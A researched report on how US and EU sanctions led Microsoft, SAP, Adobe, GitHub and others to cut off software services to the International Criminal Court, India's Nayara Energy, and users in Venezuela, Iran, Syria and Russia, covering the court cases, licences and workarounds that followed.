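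It is unclear from Sputnik's summary whether "enterprise software" includes rented servers or AI models that the court might use to translate and search evidence. A cautious compliance department could treat either as outside the license and ask OFAC first.

The license also lowers the risk of secondary sanctions for European suppliers, because Washington now permits Americans to do the same work. Just before the designation, a German or Dutch firm that maintained the court's office software could not know what Washington would allow.

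### Moving to openDesk

The court began preparing well before it knew there would be a license. By October 2025 it had chosen openDesk, a package of existing open-source programs for email, calendars, documents, file storage, chat and video calls. Anyone may run the programs on their own machines or pay a host to run them, and no supplier can disable them by cancelling a subscription.

But a company still has to run the servers and install the security updates, and that company can withdraw. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court, according to *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology publication CNews.

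Ten days earlier, CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) had reported a much more ambitious plan, in which the court would give up every information system owned by a company under American jurisdiction and put money into replacing them. Read literally, that would cover not only word processing and email but also the evidence software that the prosecutor's office bought from companies in Chicago and Boston.

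The best evidence of the court's preparations is an interview that Nazhat Shameem Khan, one of the deputy prosecutors Washington sanctioned in August 2025, gave the Financial Times in late September 2026. She said the court had done "a lot of work" to protect itself from future sanctions. *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026), Reuters' summary of the interview, reports that over the past year the court had been moving its office software from Microsoft to openDesk and had found workarounds for health insurance and banking. It had also paid employees months in advance in case sanctions interrupted the payroll.

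*ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), from the Dutch news agency ANP, goes further than Reuters and states that the court no longer uses Microsoft's software, citing the same Financial Times article. Reuters' wording would also fit a move that was still under way. Neither agency says how many mailboxes or staff were moved, and both describe office software without mentioning the evidence systems. The reports therefore suggest that the court had largely left Microsoft for everyday office work by late September, but they do not show that it had become independent of American technology.

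The evidence systems are probably the hardest software to replace. A document saved in a Microsoft format opens in openDesk, perhaps with a few broken tables. But an evidence database also holds years of labels, redactions, links between documents and records of who handled each item. Prosecutors may need those records to prove that nobody has tampered with the evidence. Moving all that during a trial could lead the defence to challenge the evidence. If License 14 covers these systems, the court can take longer to move them and first finish the cases that depend on them.

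Banking may be harder still, because the court cannot set up its own bank the way it can install its own email server, and European banks clear their dollar payments through the United States. On the day of the designation, DAWN warned that these banks were moving closer to abandoning the court "out of fear of Washington". DAWN is a campaign group, but its warning is consistent with how British banks treated Karim Khan in 2025. The court evidently had the same worry, since it had paid salaries months ahead.

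Shameem Khan had good reason to sound confident two weeks before an expected designation, to reassure her staff and to make sanctions look less worthwhile. The governments that supported the court praised its preparations but still expected the sanctions to significantly affect its work and its employees.

### The report that Microsoft had already left

On 24 September 2026, about two weeks before the designation, *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court because of American sanctions. If the report was right, Microsoft stopped working with the whole court before the law required it to, which would be far broader over-compliance than anything in the 2025 dispute over Khan's mailbox.

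The court's account, published the next day, does not support this. Shameem Khan described the court moving its software away from Microsoft. The Reuters and ANP summaries of her interview don't mention Microsoft refusing to serve the court, and ANP's headline says the court had stopped using Microsoft. It is hard to tell from outside which party ended a software contract, so a report that the court was leaving Microsoft could easily have been retold as Microsoft cutting off the court.

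Without confirmation of the report from Microsoft or the court, the better-supported account is that the court left Microsoft. The company had said publicly in October 2025 that nothing prevented it from serving the court, and the law had not changed since. There are still reasons not to dismiss the report altogether. Reuters had revealed that same week that the administration had sanctions on the whole court ready, and a supplier's lawyers might well have wanted it to stop serving the court before they were imposed. If the report about ProcoliX is right, at least one provider did leave that month. Microsoft could also have declined a particular renewal or project while the court was moving the rest of its work elsewhere.

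If Microsoft did withdraw in September because it feared a designation, License 14 removed much of the legal reason for withdrawing two weeks later, but by then the court had little reason to return to Microsoft.

### The response from the court's member states

Rubio said that the United States expected its allies to join the action against the court. Lee reported that if they refused, the United States would continue to dismantle the court "piece by piece". Eight allies refused the same day. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Joint Statement on Support for the International Criminal Court (ICC)* (2026), the foreign ministers of five EU countries (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) and of Britain, Canada and Japan wrote that they regretted and strongly disagreed with the sanctions.

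The ministers committed themselves to very little in the statement. They did not promise to protect the court's suppliers or banks, or threaten to retaliate against the United States. They also described the harm the sanctions would do "if put into effect", although OFAC had put the court on its list that day. They may have written the text beforehand, or seen the 180 days as a chance to prevent the worst of the harm. They rejected the sanctions but offered "constructive and inclusive dialogue" with countries outside the court before its member states' annual assembly in December 2026. This offer at least partly answered Washington's demand for progress in talks.

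UN Secretary-General António Guterres also objected. His spokesman said he was "deeply alarmed", particularly about cases that the UN Security Council had referred to the court, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions on ICC draw criticism from UN, member states* (2026). The Council has referred two, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The United States abstained on Darfur but voted to refer Libya, so its sanctions now threaten an investigation it had requested.

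The Netherlands had the most to do, because it hosts the court and most of the staff live there. Quell reported that it had been preparing for weeks. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option", but he was talking to the European Commission so that the EU could use it quickly if necessary. DAWN wanted the EU to act at once. It also urged the court's prosecutors to charge Trump and Rubio with obstructing justice, which was unlikely to help the ministers' dialogue.

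The European Parliament gave the court and its officials the 2026 Sakharov Prize, its annual human rights award, as Mr. Online's *Internationaal Strafhof wint Sacharov-prijs te midden van Amerikaanse sancties* (2026) reported on 26 October. The prize clearly showed political support, but it does not protect banks or software companies from American penalties.

A lawsuit could change the court's position more than any of these statements. When the US designated the court, three of its judges were suing the US government to overturn their own sanctions and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The court's designation rests on the same order. If an American court strikes down the whole order, the ICC's designation would lose its legal basis unless the President issues a new order. A ruling that only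 removes the three judges from the list would leave the ICC under sanctions.

By December, the governments' support had made little practical difference to officials who were personally under sanctions. Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026) reported on 1 December that Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who had lost her Amazon account, could not transfer money or use Google Maps on a recent visit to London. Britain had signed the joint statement less than eight weeks earlier. Prost had money frozen in Britain and had contacted the British authorities about it.

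## Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025

On 18 July 2025 the European Union, not the United States, sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy as part of its eighteenth package of measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. It did so mainly because the Russian state oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of Nayara. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off service to Nayara in India, where EU law does not apply. It restored the service about eight days later, before any court had ordered it to.

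Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar, on the coast of Gujarat, that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. According to S&P Global (2025), the company has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of the country's filling stations. Russian oil made up 72 percent of the crude that reached Vadinar in 2025 through late July.

### Eight days without email

Reports differ on when Microsoft suspended the service. The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*, a news agency story from 30 July, says "earlier this week", and The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says Monday, which was 28 July. But Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that sources told Reuters Microsoft had halted services "since last Tuesday". That was most likely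 22 July, because the article covers the lawsuit Nayara announced on 28 July.

The earlier date also fits the other events better. By that Monday Nayara had found a replacement email supplier, drafted a petition and got its lawyers in front of a judge, which is a lot to do in one day. The dispute became public that Monday, and the later reports probably give that date by mistake.

Nayara's employees lost their Outlook email and Teams messaging accounts. Nayara also complained that Microsoft was blocking the company from its own data and from software covered by fully paid-up licences. It turned to Rediff, a Mumbai business email provider, which could give staff working mailboxes but could not retrieve their old messages and files from Microsoft's cloud.

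The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft suspended services without notice or consultation, and that neither US nor Indian law required it to. The trade publication WorldECR also reported the complaint in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), but received no response from Microsoft.

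### The petition in the Delhi High Court

Nayara went to court under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act of 1996, which lets a company whose contract sends disputes to arbitration ask a judge for temporary protection. According to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Nayara's lawyers argued that the suspension broke the Microsoft Business and Services Agreement, the contract under which Nayara bought the services. The judge therefore had to decide only whether Nayara should have its email back until arbitrators could settle whether EU sanctions excused Microsoft.

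Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court first heard the petition on Monday 28 July. Nobody appeared for Microsoft. His order, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), did not grant the injunction Nayara wanted. He told Nayara to get the papers to Microsoft's Indian subsidiary by the next day and set the next hearing for Wednesday.

Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the hearing, according to The Free Press Journal. Nayara's lawyers told the judge that they no longer needed an urgent order but wanted the case to continue. He instead closed it in his second order, the Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025), which left Nayara free to file again if necessary and left "all rights and contentions of the parties" open. On 6 August,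 at Nayara's request, he adjusted those terms in a new order, under which Nayara could send Microsoft a list of its grievances and Microsoft would address them.

Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR repeated this in its headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). None of the three orders supports that claim, and Justice Kaurav never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the contract. The petition may still have got Nayara what it wanted, because Microsoft backed down on the morning its lawyers would have had to defend the cutoff in open court.

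### Shipping and storage

Shipowners and oil traders began to avoid Nayara as soon as the EU listed it, and ships cancelled pickups at Vadinar. The company was therefore in serious trouble that July for reasons that had little to do with email. A refinery that cannot ship its fuel has to store it, and must refine less once its tanks are full. The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Halts All Services to Nayara Refinery Amid EU Sanctions* reports that Vadinar ran at as little as 70 percent of capacity in July, or about 280,000 barrels a day, down from more than 100 percent before the sanctions.

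The lost email must have made it harder to find other ships and buyers, but it did not cause the slowdown. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* attributes the reduced output to a shortage of fuel storage and vessel owners who wanted to end their contracts. Restoring the email did not bring the ships back. No good evidence shows that the cutoff by itself reduced Nayara's fuel output, so the case is a poor measure of how much damage a cloud provider can do to an oil refinery.

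### Why Microsoft may have thought EU law bound it

Microsoft has not published its legal reasoning, so its motives can only be inferred. Nayara was right that US law did not require the cutoff in July 2025. American sanctions on Rosneft at the time restricted certain financing and oil projects but did not block Rosneft or Nayara. However, EU law can bind parts of an American company.

The EU's asset-freeze rules apply to companies incorporated in an EU country, to EU citizens wherever they live, and to anyone else for business done wholly or partly in the EU. The rules forbid making funds or "economic resources" available to a listed party, even indirectly. An economic resource is any asset, tangible or intangible, that the recipient could use to obtain money, goods or services. A software licence might count, but it is less clear that an email account does.

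Nayara's contract appears to have been with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which is not an EU company, but Microsoft also has a large Irish subsidiary, data centres in several EU countries and engineers who are EU citizens. If any of these were involved in delivering Nayara's email, Microsoft could have been doing part of the business in Europe. Microsoft's use of Irish systems had already figured in its 2023 settlement with OFAC, and similar connections in Nayara's case could have exposed it to European penalties.

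The timing may have made Microsoft's lawyers more nervous. An EU directive had given member states until May 2025, two months before the listing, to criminalize serious, deliberate breaches of EU sanctions. Microsoft also had far more business to protect in Europe than with one Indian refiner.

Microsoft's only substantial public statement supports the view that it took EU law seriously. On the day Microsoft restored the service, Hydrocarbon Processing quoted it as being in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity". Microsoft would have had little to discuss if it had been sure EU law did not apply, although it may also have simply wanted to stay on good terms with Brussels.

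### How it could restore the service so quickly

Technically, restoration was easy, because suspending a tenancy does not delete what is in it. Nayara confirmed afterwards that its data was intact.

The legal basis for restoring the service is less clear, because the sanctions had not changed. Nayara was still on the EU list on 30 July, and Microsoft described its talks with the EU as continuing, which suggests that it restored the service without waiting for a final answer. A formal exemption would normally have come from a national authority, such as Ireland's, rather than from Brussels. Microsoft may have found a way to serve Nayara without European staff or systems, or its lawyers may have reconsidered and decided that Microsoft's Indian subsidiary had been free to continue the service throughout.

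The hearing gave Microsoft another reason to restore the service quickly. If Justice Kaurav had granted an injunction, the Indian subsidiary would have had to comply or defy an Indian court, and other customers could have cited the ruling. Microsoft avoided that precedent and kept its legal arguments by restoring the service before the court could rule.

Whichever explanation is right, Microsoft seems to have had a choice. That makes the original suspension look at least partly like over-compliance, unless European officials gave the company a private assurance between 22 and 30 July. American sanctions would have left it much less choice. If OFAC had blocked Nayara, Microsoft's American parent would have needed a license to restore the email, however strong Nayara's case in Delhi was.

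### Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake

That nearly happened three months later, when the United States put Rosneft on OFAC's sanctions list on 22 October 2025. The 50 percent rule extended the block to every company that Rosneft at least half owned. Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of Nayara, 0.87 of a percentage point below the threshold.

The rule adds together the stakes of all blocked owners, so the other shareholders also matter. Kesani Enterprises, a holding company, owns another 49.13 percent of Nayara, and small investors own the remaining 1.74 percent. Kesani belongs to United Capital Partners, a Russian investment group, and to a subsidiary of Italy's Mareterra Group.

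If OFAC also designated United Capital Partners, Nayara's status would depend on how much of Kesani the group owned. If it owned half or more, Kesani would be blocked and its entire 49.13 percent stake in Nayara would count. This would bring blocked ownership of Nayara to 98.26 percent, so Nayara would be blocked as well. If the group owned only 49 percent of Kesani, OFAC would count none of Kesani's stake, and Nayara would stay just under the 50 percent threshold. A small change in a holding company's ownership could therefore determine whether US companies may provide email services to a refinery in Gujarat.

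If Rosneft had owned 50 percent of Nayara, Microsoft would have had to treat Nayara like Rosneft. OFAC gave US persons until 21 November 2025 to wind down dealings with Rosneft and the companies it owned, so Nayara would have had about a month to move its email. After that, Microsoft's American parent company could not have supplied Nayara without a further license. The Russia sanctions do not directly bind Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, but it would have had little to sell without the parent's software and servers. An Indian court order to continue service therefore might not have kept Nayara's email working.

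Washington might have granted an exception. Soon after Washington sanctioned Rosneft, OFAC issued a license for dealings with the company's German subsidiaries, which own shares in refineries that Germany depends on. India could have made a similar argument about Vadinar, but it would have had to request the exception from Washington.

Rosneft bought its stake in 2017, when the narrower American sanctions on it already used a 50 percent threshold, so it may have deliberately kept the stake below that level. Rosneft has stressed that it is not Nayara's controlling shareholder and that an independent board runs the refiner. Control did not matter for the EU sanctions, because the EU had listed Nayara by name, and it does not matter under OFAC's rule, which is based only on ownership. OFAC can still designate Nayara separately, and it advises companies to be careful with businesses in which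 a blocked person has a large minority stake. A cautious provider could have read that advice as a reason to stop serving Nayara.

### The longer dispute with SAP

Nayara's trouble with Microsoft was short compared with its trouble with SAP, the German company whose software many large firms use for accounting, purchasing and stock control. SAP suspended support around 24 July 2025, probably two days after Microsoft cut Nayara off. Nayara lost maintenance for its main SAP system, access to SAP's marketplace and expert services, and the keys its programmers needed to modify SAP's code.

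The software seems to have kept running, but Nayara could not update it. When India changed its goods and services tax in September 2025, Nayara could not get the update it needed to apply the new rules. It also faced a growing risk of security holes and faults that nobody would repair.

Nayara sued SAP that September, but the judge refused urgent relief until SAP had replied in writing, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. Amit Sibal, a senior lawyer who had also appeared for Microsoft in July, told the court that SAP's officials would be jailed in Germany if it restored the services. Outlook Business reported that SAP's Indian subsidiary said it could not provide the support without its German parent. Sibal also said that SAP had not yet released the tax update to any other customer.

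SAP's position was much clearer than Microsoft's. Its parent is a German company, so EU sanctions bind everything it does worldwide. This probably explains why SAP held out for almost fourteen months, while Microsoft gave way in about eight days.

On 21 September 2026 Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP India to restore all the support Nayara had before 24 July 2025. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) sets out his reasons. The contract was under Indian law and gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. SAP India was a separate company from its parent and, in the judge's view, could keep providing the service. It could not rely on "unproven EU sanctions" at this stage to argue that performing the contract had become impossible. He also pointed to the oil crisis that had followed the American and Israeli war with Iran. He refused a request from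 SAP's lawyer to hold the judgment back for a few weeks.

The ruling is the closest an Indian court has come to answering the question that Justice Kaurav left open, but it is only interim. Jha's headline, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*, makes it sound more final than it is, since Justice Mahajan found only that SAP appeared to have broken the contract. Parts of his reasoning are also open to challenge. The court said Nayara meets around 8 percent of India's energy needs, but the usual figure is 8 percent of its refining capacity, which is a much smaller share of its energy because India gets most of its energy from coal.

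If SAP India depends on engineers and code from Germany, its parent must choose between breaking German law and letting the subsidiary disobey an Indian court's order. Nayara appears to have kept the advantage. On 18 November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order for Nayara's software support to continue despite the sanctions.

### India's reaction

The Indian government objected to the EU's listing but did little in public about the software. It said it does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, meaning those that a country or bloc imposes without the United Nations, and that it would meet its own legal obligations. India had no law like the EU's blocking statute that would have forbidden Microsoft's Indian subsidiary to comply with foreign sanctions. Nayara instead had to rely on its contracts, suing each supplier separately and waiting for the courts.

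Indian officials started to promote domestic software soon afterwards. In September 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that he was moving his documents, spreadsheets and presentations to Zoho, an Indian competitor of Microsoft. The government was running a wider campaign for Indian-made goods at the time, after the United States had put heavy tariffs on Indian exports, so it would be wrong to credit the promotion of domestic software mainly to Nayara.

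Buying Indian software would help more against American sanctions than against the European sanctions that hit Nayara. Zoho, an Indian software company, has a Dutch subsidiary and data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. If a company on the EU's sanctions list became a customer, Zoho's lawyers would have to ask much the same questions about European staff and systems as Microsoft's lawyers presumably did in July 2025.

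## Cutoffs of whole countries: Venezuela, Iran and Russia

When the European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list, Microsoft could find the customer by searching its records for the name. To comply with a rule aimed at a country or a type of software, a provider has to work out where its account holders live, which of them work for the government and what they use the software for. Since 2019 American companies have answered those questions very differently, sometimes under the same law.

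### Adobe in Venezuela, 2019

On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of the Venezuelan government. Two months later Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela, free or paid. Customers had until 28 October to download their files. In *Adobe to Ban Users From Venezuela*, Tsai quotes Adobe's notice to customers that the order in practice prohibited "almost all transactions and services" with individuals in Venezuela. Adobe also refused refunds, saying the order forbade them.

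Adobe's cutoff went far beyond what the order required. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out at the time that the order covered the government's property and not business with private citizens. OFAC's guidance confirms that US persons may deal with "the country or people of Venezuela" if the dealing involves no blocked person and breaks no other sanctions order. The Next Web's *Adobe cancels all Venezuelan accounts, highlighting problems with subscription apps* (2019) reported that other big technology companies had made no similar move.

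Adobe had reason to worry, because the block extended to any company in which the Venezuelan government owned at least half, and Adobe could not easily tell a wedding photographer from a designer at the state oil company who paid with a personal card. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela*, noted that the order was "not a full embargo" but warned that companies risked sanctions themselves if they gave the government material support. Closing every account removed the risk, and Venezuela's economy had shrunk so much by 2019 that Adobe probably gave up little revenue.

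After customers complained that Adobe had misread the order and was keeping their money, the company reversed its position on refunds, The Register (2019) reported on 10 October. At the end of the month, Adobe announced it had obtained a US license covering all its "Digital Media products and services" in Venezuela, according to Engadget. It promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days.

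Under OFAC's interpretation, Adobe needed no license to serve ordinary Venezuelans. A license could still protect the company if some customers turned out to work for the state, and it let Adobe reverse its decision without admitting it had been wrong. The episode lasted about three weeks and ended without requiring any change to the sanctions.

### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts source code for software developers. In July 2019 it began restricting accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other territories under broad US sanctions. Its legal position differed from Adobe's because these sanctions did restrict dealings with almost everyone who lived there. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said the company had tried to do no more than the law required (Short, 2019, *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea*).

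GitHub closed private repositories and paid services to these users but left public repositories open. In *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), the company contrasted this with providers that block a sanctioned country completely. In its current rules, GitHub justifies the public service as support for "personal communications", which resembles IEEPA's exemption for personal communication. Free public code hosting fits that exemption much better than Karim Khan's work email account did.

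GitHub treated private code much more harshly. Sanctions law leaves it unclear whether a provider may return stored data, and GitHub concluded that it could not let restricted users download or delete what was in their private repositories. A user with a free individual account could regain access by making the repository public, but only for personal communication, and could not undo the change. A developer in Tehran with an unfinished commercial app therefore had to choose between losing access to the code and exposing it to competitors.

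GitHub decides whom to restrict using internet addresses, payment history and other signs of location, and says it ignores nationality and ethnicity. Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old developer who had lived in Crimea all his life, told the news site ZDNet that he could get his account back only by proving that he did not live there. The appeals process could correct a mistake about where someone lived, so it could not help Kashkin, whom GitHub had correctly located in Crimea.

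In March 2020, GitHub archived many repositories of Aurelia, a free toolkit for building web applications, and shut down the project's website. Rob Eisenberg, who led the project, lived in Seattle and worked for Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. According to DevClass' *Microsoft sub GitHub cites US sanctions as it pulls repo access*, GitHub restored the repositories in under two hours and Friedman apologised. GitHub's rules allow it to restrict an organisation whose key members have sufficient ties to a sanctioned territory, so one person's location can affect everyone on a project. An unknown developer in Turkey or Armenia might well have waited longer.

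Slack, a workplace messaging company, had made similar mistakes in December 2018. Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher, said Slack's ban went further than the law required, and Slack apologised for handling it badly, according to *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* by Investigating & Archiving the Scholarly Git Experience.

Users can also lose a service because its supplier changes hosts. In 2018 GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, moved its website to Google's cloud and warned users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria that they might lose access. A reader quoted the warning in the comments on *GitHub starts blocking developers in countries facing US trade sanctions* (2019), an item on the Linux news site LWN. GitLab attributed the problem to legal restrictions that Google had told it about, although GitLab's users had no contract with Google.

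### The license for Iran

GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (January 2021) that it had obtained a US license to serve developers in Iran. The license covers individuals and organisations, public and private repositories, and free and paid services. GitHub said it had spent two years persuading OFAC that the service advanced free speech and the free flow of information, which are American foreign policy goals. It then began lifting its restrictions in Iran, but still lacked permission to restore full service in Syria or Crimea.

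Permission for GitHub did not cover every company it depended on. GitHub warns Iranian customers that its payment processors may still refuse payments from Iran, so an Iranian developer can be legally allowed to buy a subscription but unable to pay for it. Sanctioned persons and certain government officials also remain excluded.

OFAC has since tried to deal with the wider chain of suppliers. Under guidance updated in May 2024, a cloud provider may support a foreign customer's services to people in Iran if it checks, using information it has in the ordinary course of business, that the customer is not blocked and that the services fall into permitted categories. A Canadian company offering a permitted messaging app to Iranians could therefore keep its American servers. Washington was trying to keep ordinary Iranians online while continuing to sanction their government, which would work only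 if cautious providers believed the permission protected them.

### From stopped sales to a ban in Russia

The cutoff in Russia began as a business decision. Within about two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all stopped selling cloud services to new customers in Russia, though no general ban required them to. Most existing customers kept their accounts, but the companies had to drop banks and others on Washington's sanctions list.

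GitHub's suspensions that April also affected people outside Russia. In *GitHub suspending Russian accounts* (2022), the developer Jesse Squires described how suspending an account removed the user's comments, bug reports and proposed changes from other people's projects. Code already accepted into those projects remained. Squires did not know whether GitHub had intended the removals. A project that a suspended Russian user had helped run for years could lose the only written explanation of why its code worked as it did.

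The EU turned part of the cutoff into law in December 2023. It banned the supply of certain software to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia, and gave suppliers until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts. The list reproduced by Better Regulation covers enterprise software and design and manufacturing software. The first group includes programs for planning production, managing customers, running supply chains, keeping accounts and administering staff. The second includes computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which engineers use to draw machine parts, and programs for modelling buildings.

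In March 2024 Softline, a large Russian software reseller, announced that Microsoft would cut off Russian organisations from more than 50 cloud products on 20 March. Microsoft later postponed the cutoff to the end of the month. Private individuals were not affected. The timing suggests that Microsoft was responding to the EU's deadline, because the equivalent American ban was still six months away. As with Nayara, EU law had apparently led an American company to cut off customers outside the EU, but this time the rule covered a class of software and applied to the companies of an entire country.

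The EU has since widened the ban. In February 2025, it applied similar software restrictions to the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex. That July, it added certain banking and finance software, according to VATupdate's *EU Implements 18th Sanctions Package Against Russia, Expands Trade Restrictions with Belarus* (2025).

In October 2025 the EU extended its sanctions on Russia to AI. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes restrictions on giving the Russian government or Russian entities access to AI models, or to platforms for training, adapting and running them. The same measure covers high-performance computing, including access to the graphics processors that most AI models run on, so it restricts both the use of a provider's model and the computing power a customer would need to run its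 own.

### What OFAC prohibited in 2024

The American ban rests on Executive Order 14071 of April 2022. The order lets the Treasury, after consulting the State Department, forbid US persons to supply "any category of services" it chooses to people in Russia. The Treasury could therefore add software without a new order from the President. OFAC's director did so on 12 June 2024 in a determination of about a page, which took effect on 12 September.

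OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) prohibits supplying "IT consultancy and design services" of any kind. It also prohibits supplying "IT support services and cloud-based services", but only for enterprise management software and design and manufacturing software. Both prohibitions cover direct or indirect supply "to any person located in the Russian Federation", whatever the type of customer.

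OFAC included three exclusions. US persons may still serve a Russian entity that is "owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, by a United States person", such as an American manufacturer's Moscow subsidiary. They may provide services for the "wind down or divestiture" of an entity in Russia that no Russian person owns or controls, which helps, for example, a German company sell its factory and leave. They may also provide services for software that the Commerce Department allows, or would allow if its export rules covered that software.

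The last exclusion lets Commerce decide much of what remains legal. Alongside the determination, Commerce issued its own rule that requires a license to send the same kinds of software to Russia or Belarus, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New Prohibitions on Providing SaaS Services to Russia*. That rule took effect on 16 September, according to Willkie (2024). If Commerce licenses a Russian hospital's accounting program, OFAC lets an American company host and support it without a second license.

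OFAC's guidance gives examples that show how narrow the ban on cloud software is:

| Service from a US company | Customer | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a cloud system for planning a company's resources | Russian company | Yes |
| A patch that fixes a bug in a CAD program | Russian company | Yes |
| Customising a web application for internal use | Russian company | Yes |
| Subscription to cloud software for electronic health records | Russian company | No |
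| Free, publicly available web email, spreadsheets and documents | Russian people and companies | No |
| Internet access and domain name services | Russian company | No |
| Virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location | Customers in Russia | No |

OFAC defines "cloud-based services" as the delivery of software in the listed categories over the internet. That definition does not include plain rented servers or general-purpose AI models. An AI feature inside a listed program would presumably count, however, and building a custom AI system for a Russian company would probably be a forbidden design service. The voluntary stop of 2022 was broader than the law in this respect, because Amazon had already decided not to rent servers to new Russian customers, although it could lawfully have kept renting some to them after September 2024, subject to the other sanctions.

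The guidance also restricts supply through other countries. A US company may not sell accounting software to a foreign reseller that has said it will pass the product on to a Russian company. But it may sell cloud software for building design to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary, if the subsidiary has its own office and business abroad and does not share the software with its parent. These two customers can look the same from the outside. OFAC gives one warning sign, which is that employees of the Russian parent call the US supplier for technical help, but a careful buyer would prevent such calls.

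### How Russian companies adapted

Some customers moved to Russian clouds, such as those run by Yandex, VK and the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The research firm iKS-Consulting estimated that the Russian market for rented cloud infrastructure grew by about a third in 2023, to roughly 120 billion roubles. That growth came before the notices of March 2024, and some of it reflects inflation and demand that would have existed anyway. By the time the notices came, though, Russian companies had had two years' warning that American providers might leave, and the domestic providers were ready for new customers.

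The Russian government also restricted foreign technology. In March 2022 President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in their critical infrastructure by January 2025. Because the American cutoff and the Russian ban overlapped, it is hard to say which of them caused a particular ministry to switch. Moscow also blocks foreign services, including Facebook and Instagram since 2022, so when a Russian cannot open an American website, the Russian censor may be responsible.

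Replacement was easiest where good Russian products already existed. The Russian company 1C dominated the country's accounting software before the war and updates its programs when Russian tax law changes, so a Russian wholesaler could avoid the problem Nayara had when SAP withheld its Indian tax update. Advanced engineering software is harder to replace because an aircraft maker has years of designs in a foreign file format and must recheck every part after converting it.

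Many companies did not replace their foreign software. Some kept running programs already installed on their own computers, disabling the licence check if necessary. Others bought subscriptions through firms in countries such as Kazakhstan and Turkey, or used accounts registered abroad. Outsiders cannot reliably count these users, who have good reason to hide. Those running old copies miss security updates, and those relying on a foreign middleman can lose the service again if the provider notices.

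The cutoff was fairly effective at ending open, direct sales of American cloud software to Russian companies, but much less effective at stopping them from using American software. It raised their costs and made their systems less secure. OFAC's stated purpose was to hurt the weapons industry, and it is much harder to establish whether the cutoff did so. Russia kept increasing its arms production through 2024, but the sanctions also restricted chips, machine tools and finance, and no one has convincingly separated the effect of the software cutoff from the rest.

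American rules still leave much open to users in Russia. GitHub's list of territories where sanctions restrict its ordinary cloud service includes Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, but not Russia itself. A Russian student who is not under sanctions can therefore still work on a public project on GitHub. GitHub may not supply Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Russia without US authorisation, but the same student can still run a downloaded open-weight model at home.

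### Reopening Syria

GitHub's restrictions in Syria lasted more than six years, and for most of that time GitHub wanted to lift them but could not get a license. After Washington eased its sanctions and export controls, GitHub announced that it would restore private and paid services there and add Copilot. Ground News' *GitHub is enabling broader access for developers in Syria* (2025) dates the announcement to 5 September 2025.

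Fedora, a free operating system sponsored by the American company Red Hat, took longer to remove its firewall block on Syria. On 1 September 2025, a developer asked its governing council to reconsider the block, and the council was still reviewing it when Congress repealed further Syria sanctions that December. Fedora Magazine's *Mrhbaan Syria!* reports that after months of discussion, the firewall change itself took seconds.

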